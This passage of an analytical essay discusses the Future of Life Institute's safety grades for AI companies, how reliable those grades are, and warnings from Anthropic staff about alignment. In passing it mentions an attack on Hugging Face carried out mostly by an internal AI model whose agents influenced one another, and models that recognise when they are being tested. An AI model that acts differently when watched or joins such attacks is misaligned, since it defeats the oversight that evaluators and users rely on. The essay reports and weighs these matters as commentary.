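| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | 40 |
| Meta | D | D+ | F | 9 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | 0 |
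| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | 4 |
| xAI | D | F | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | 0 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | 0 |

According to the institute, the top three did better than the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Their grades therefore partly reward that work, and the reviewers may have thought even less of the strategies alone. Google DeepMind's D seems harsh, because its roadmap is detailed and candid about what remains unsolved. But the roadmap is a proposal by the company's researchers, and Google DeepMind has not committed to following it.

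The grades are only indirect evidence about delegating alignment research to AI, because the material behind them hardly covers that plan. OpenAI listed "Automating Alignment" among its safety teams and projects, and the institute noted Anthropic's warning that AI may soon do much of the research behind its own risk assessments. The summary of Anthropic's strategy does not include Leike's January post.

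The institute also asked the companies whether they had a plan to keep human-level AI controllable, safe and beneficial. Five companies returned the survey, and four answered yes. OpenAI and Meta pointed to public documents. Meta's was its safety framework, in which the institute had found no existential safety strategy. Anthropic and Z.ai said they had internal plans. Z.ai had not published its plan because the field was changing quickly and many solutions were still uncertain.

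### The reviewers' reasons

One reviewer argued that interpretability can't be a company's main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Researchers who find a bad goal inside a model still have to remove it. The reviewer added that even a tool that finds most problems will miss some, and that studying a model's internals ignores the setting in which the model works. The attack on Hugging Face later supported this last point, because the agents influenced one another.

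The slogan goes too far if it means that detection is useless. A monitor that reads an agent's planned action and blocks it prevents harm. Discovering that a model has a bad goal before release also helps if the company is willing to shelve the model.

Reviewers were also sceptical of alignment as the main strategy. One said that alignment arguably works too well when a chatbot encourages a suicidal user or a model helps a hacker, since the model gives the user what he wants. But the developers intended neither behaviour, so both are failures of alignment. The criticism applies better to training a model to please whoever is using it.

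The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Google DeepMind first wrote that it would pause development, then that it might, and then removed the passage. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute's criticism fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI's framework still requires a halt at the Critical level.

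OpenAI told the institute that many of its staff were already using its model before outsiders finished testing it. The reviewers saw this as a gap, and it looks more serious since the attack on Hugging Face, which was carried out mostly by an internal model.

### How far to trust the grades

The institute's summary says that no company "exceeds C-" on existential safety. This is true, since a D+ is lower than a C-, but it makes the best result sound better than it was. The grades are also less precise than they look. The institute converts each reviewer's letter to a number, averages the numbers and converts the result back. If three reviewers give a company a D, a D and a C, the average is

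(1 + 1 + 2) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33

which is a D+. Three reviewers who all gave a D+ would produce the same grade. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed. Each reviewer also decides how much weight to give each indicator.

Small changes in grade between editions therefore mean little. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. (In one place the report still lists its grade as C+.) Between editions, the institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Reviewers may have become stricter too, because a plan that seemed adequate for 2025's models may not seem adequate for 2026's. xAI's fall from D to F is larger, and it coincided with the first time the company did not return the survey.

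The institute relies mostly on public evidence, so a bad grade can reflect secrecy as well as bad safety work. A grade can also be too high, because the institute has to assume that official reports are truthful. Secrecy matters most for the companies with an F, several of which have published almost nothing on the subject. DeepSeek may have a plan that outsiders haven't seen, but they have no reason to rely on one.

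The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on the issue. In a different area of the index, it gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Some reviewers are also campaigners, including David Krueger, who called the lack of progress towards credible plans "scandalous" in a comment on the institute's website. People with these views probably grade more harshly than others would. But the institute publishes the evidence it gave reviewers, and the finding that none of the nine companies has a numerical safety plan doesn't depend on anyone's political views.

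The reviewers graded the companies before the July incidents, the pauses that followed, and the autumn proposals for speed limits and capability thresholds. The incidents would probably have lowered the grades for monitoring, and the pauses and proposals might have raised those for strategy. None of the proposals explains how to align a superintelligence, so the central criticism still applies.

### Warnings from inside Anthropic

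Employees can see much of what companies leave out of public documents. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years training models at the two companies, according to Fortune (2026), and his post had more than 150 million views within days.

According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thinks the safety work is inadequate for the pressure the companies are under, though he did not call it fake. He says researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

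He has little direct evidence against Anthropic. He had worked there for only four months, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he worried that it would have to later. From experience, he said that models recognize when someone is testing them and reason about it, which he called "just a daily fact" of working with them. Apollo's results for Astra are consistent with this.

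Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people at the companies believe. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He thinks Anthropic is trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company is not clearly on track to do so.

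Two months earlier, the institute had published a survey answer in which Anthropic said it had an internal plan. The two statements are compatible, because the survey answer was about human-level AI and Hubinger was writing about superintelligence. The delegation strategy is also a plan for finding a solution, so a company can follow it without knowing what the solution will be. But anyone who read only the survey could easily think Anthropic was much further along.

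Hubinger's pessimism is about future systems rather than the behaviour of present models. In an earlier essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he called most present models "pretty well aligned". He would probably even choose the idealised values of Claude 3 Opus, meaning what it would want on full reflection, over those of an average person. Better audit scores for today's models would therefore do little to reassure him.

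His 10% is also not the probability that Anthropic's plan fails. It covers every way that AI might kill everyone, at any company, and it depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within the decade, and that all of the risk comes from it. A total risk of 10% would then mean that the chance of extinction if superintelligence arrives is

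0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 20%

If Hubinger thinks superintelligence is almost certain within the decade, the two figures are nearly the same. The 50% is invented, and his post gave no such breakdown.

Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, added that more senior employees are generally more worried. This may be because they know more than their junior colleagues, or because the people who worried most joined early and have had time to be promoted.

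### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics said that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that protects them from smaller competitors. Axios also cautioned that such vague warnings are impossible to validate, but thought it reckless to dismiss people who have seen unreleased models.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls these stories "clearly false". He points out that many people without a stake in the companies are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Yann LeCun runs an AI company but says he isn't worried. Alexander also argues that the leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part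 in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

The survey shows that worry is common outside the companies, but it doesn't support Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned". The question he quotes covers disempowerment as well as extinction and has no ten-year limit, so the answers aren't comparable with Hubinger's figure.

Coxon's case is also hard to explain as marketing. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of endangering everyone would be unlikely to increase their value.

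Alexander argues convincingly that the fear is sincere, which is enough to refute the idea that it is a hoax. But the companies' proposals could still be self-interested. Amodei could have feared superintelligence since 2013 and still prefer rules that favor the leading company, which was Karpf's concern. People therefore have to judge a proposed law by what it would do, whatever they think of its author's motives.

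### What testimony can establish

Hubinger is well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, so his statement that it doesn't is strong evidence, especially as it agrees with what the index's reviewers concluded from public documents. He is much less able to judge whether someone will find a plan in time, because that depends on research nobody has done yet. The same would be true of an employee who was confident that the plan would work.

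Insiders can also be wrong about timing. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Worried employees at the same company also don't make independent forecasts. They talk to one another and see the same models, and many probably read the same arguments before they joined.

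Testimony would reveal more about a plan if it included details others could check, such as a test the company skipped or a result it left out of a risk report. Coxon gave no such example. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, who could look for such omissions with the same access as employees and report them if the companies let them publish their findings.
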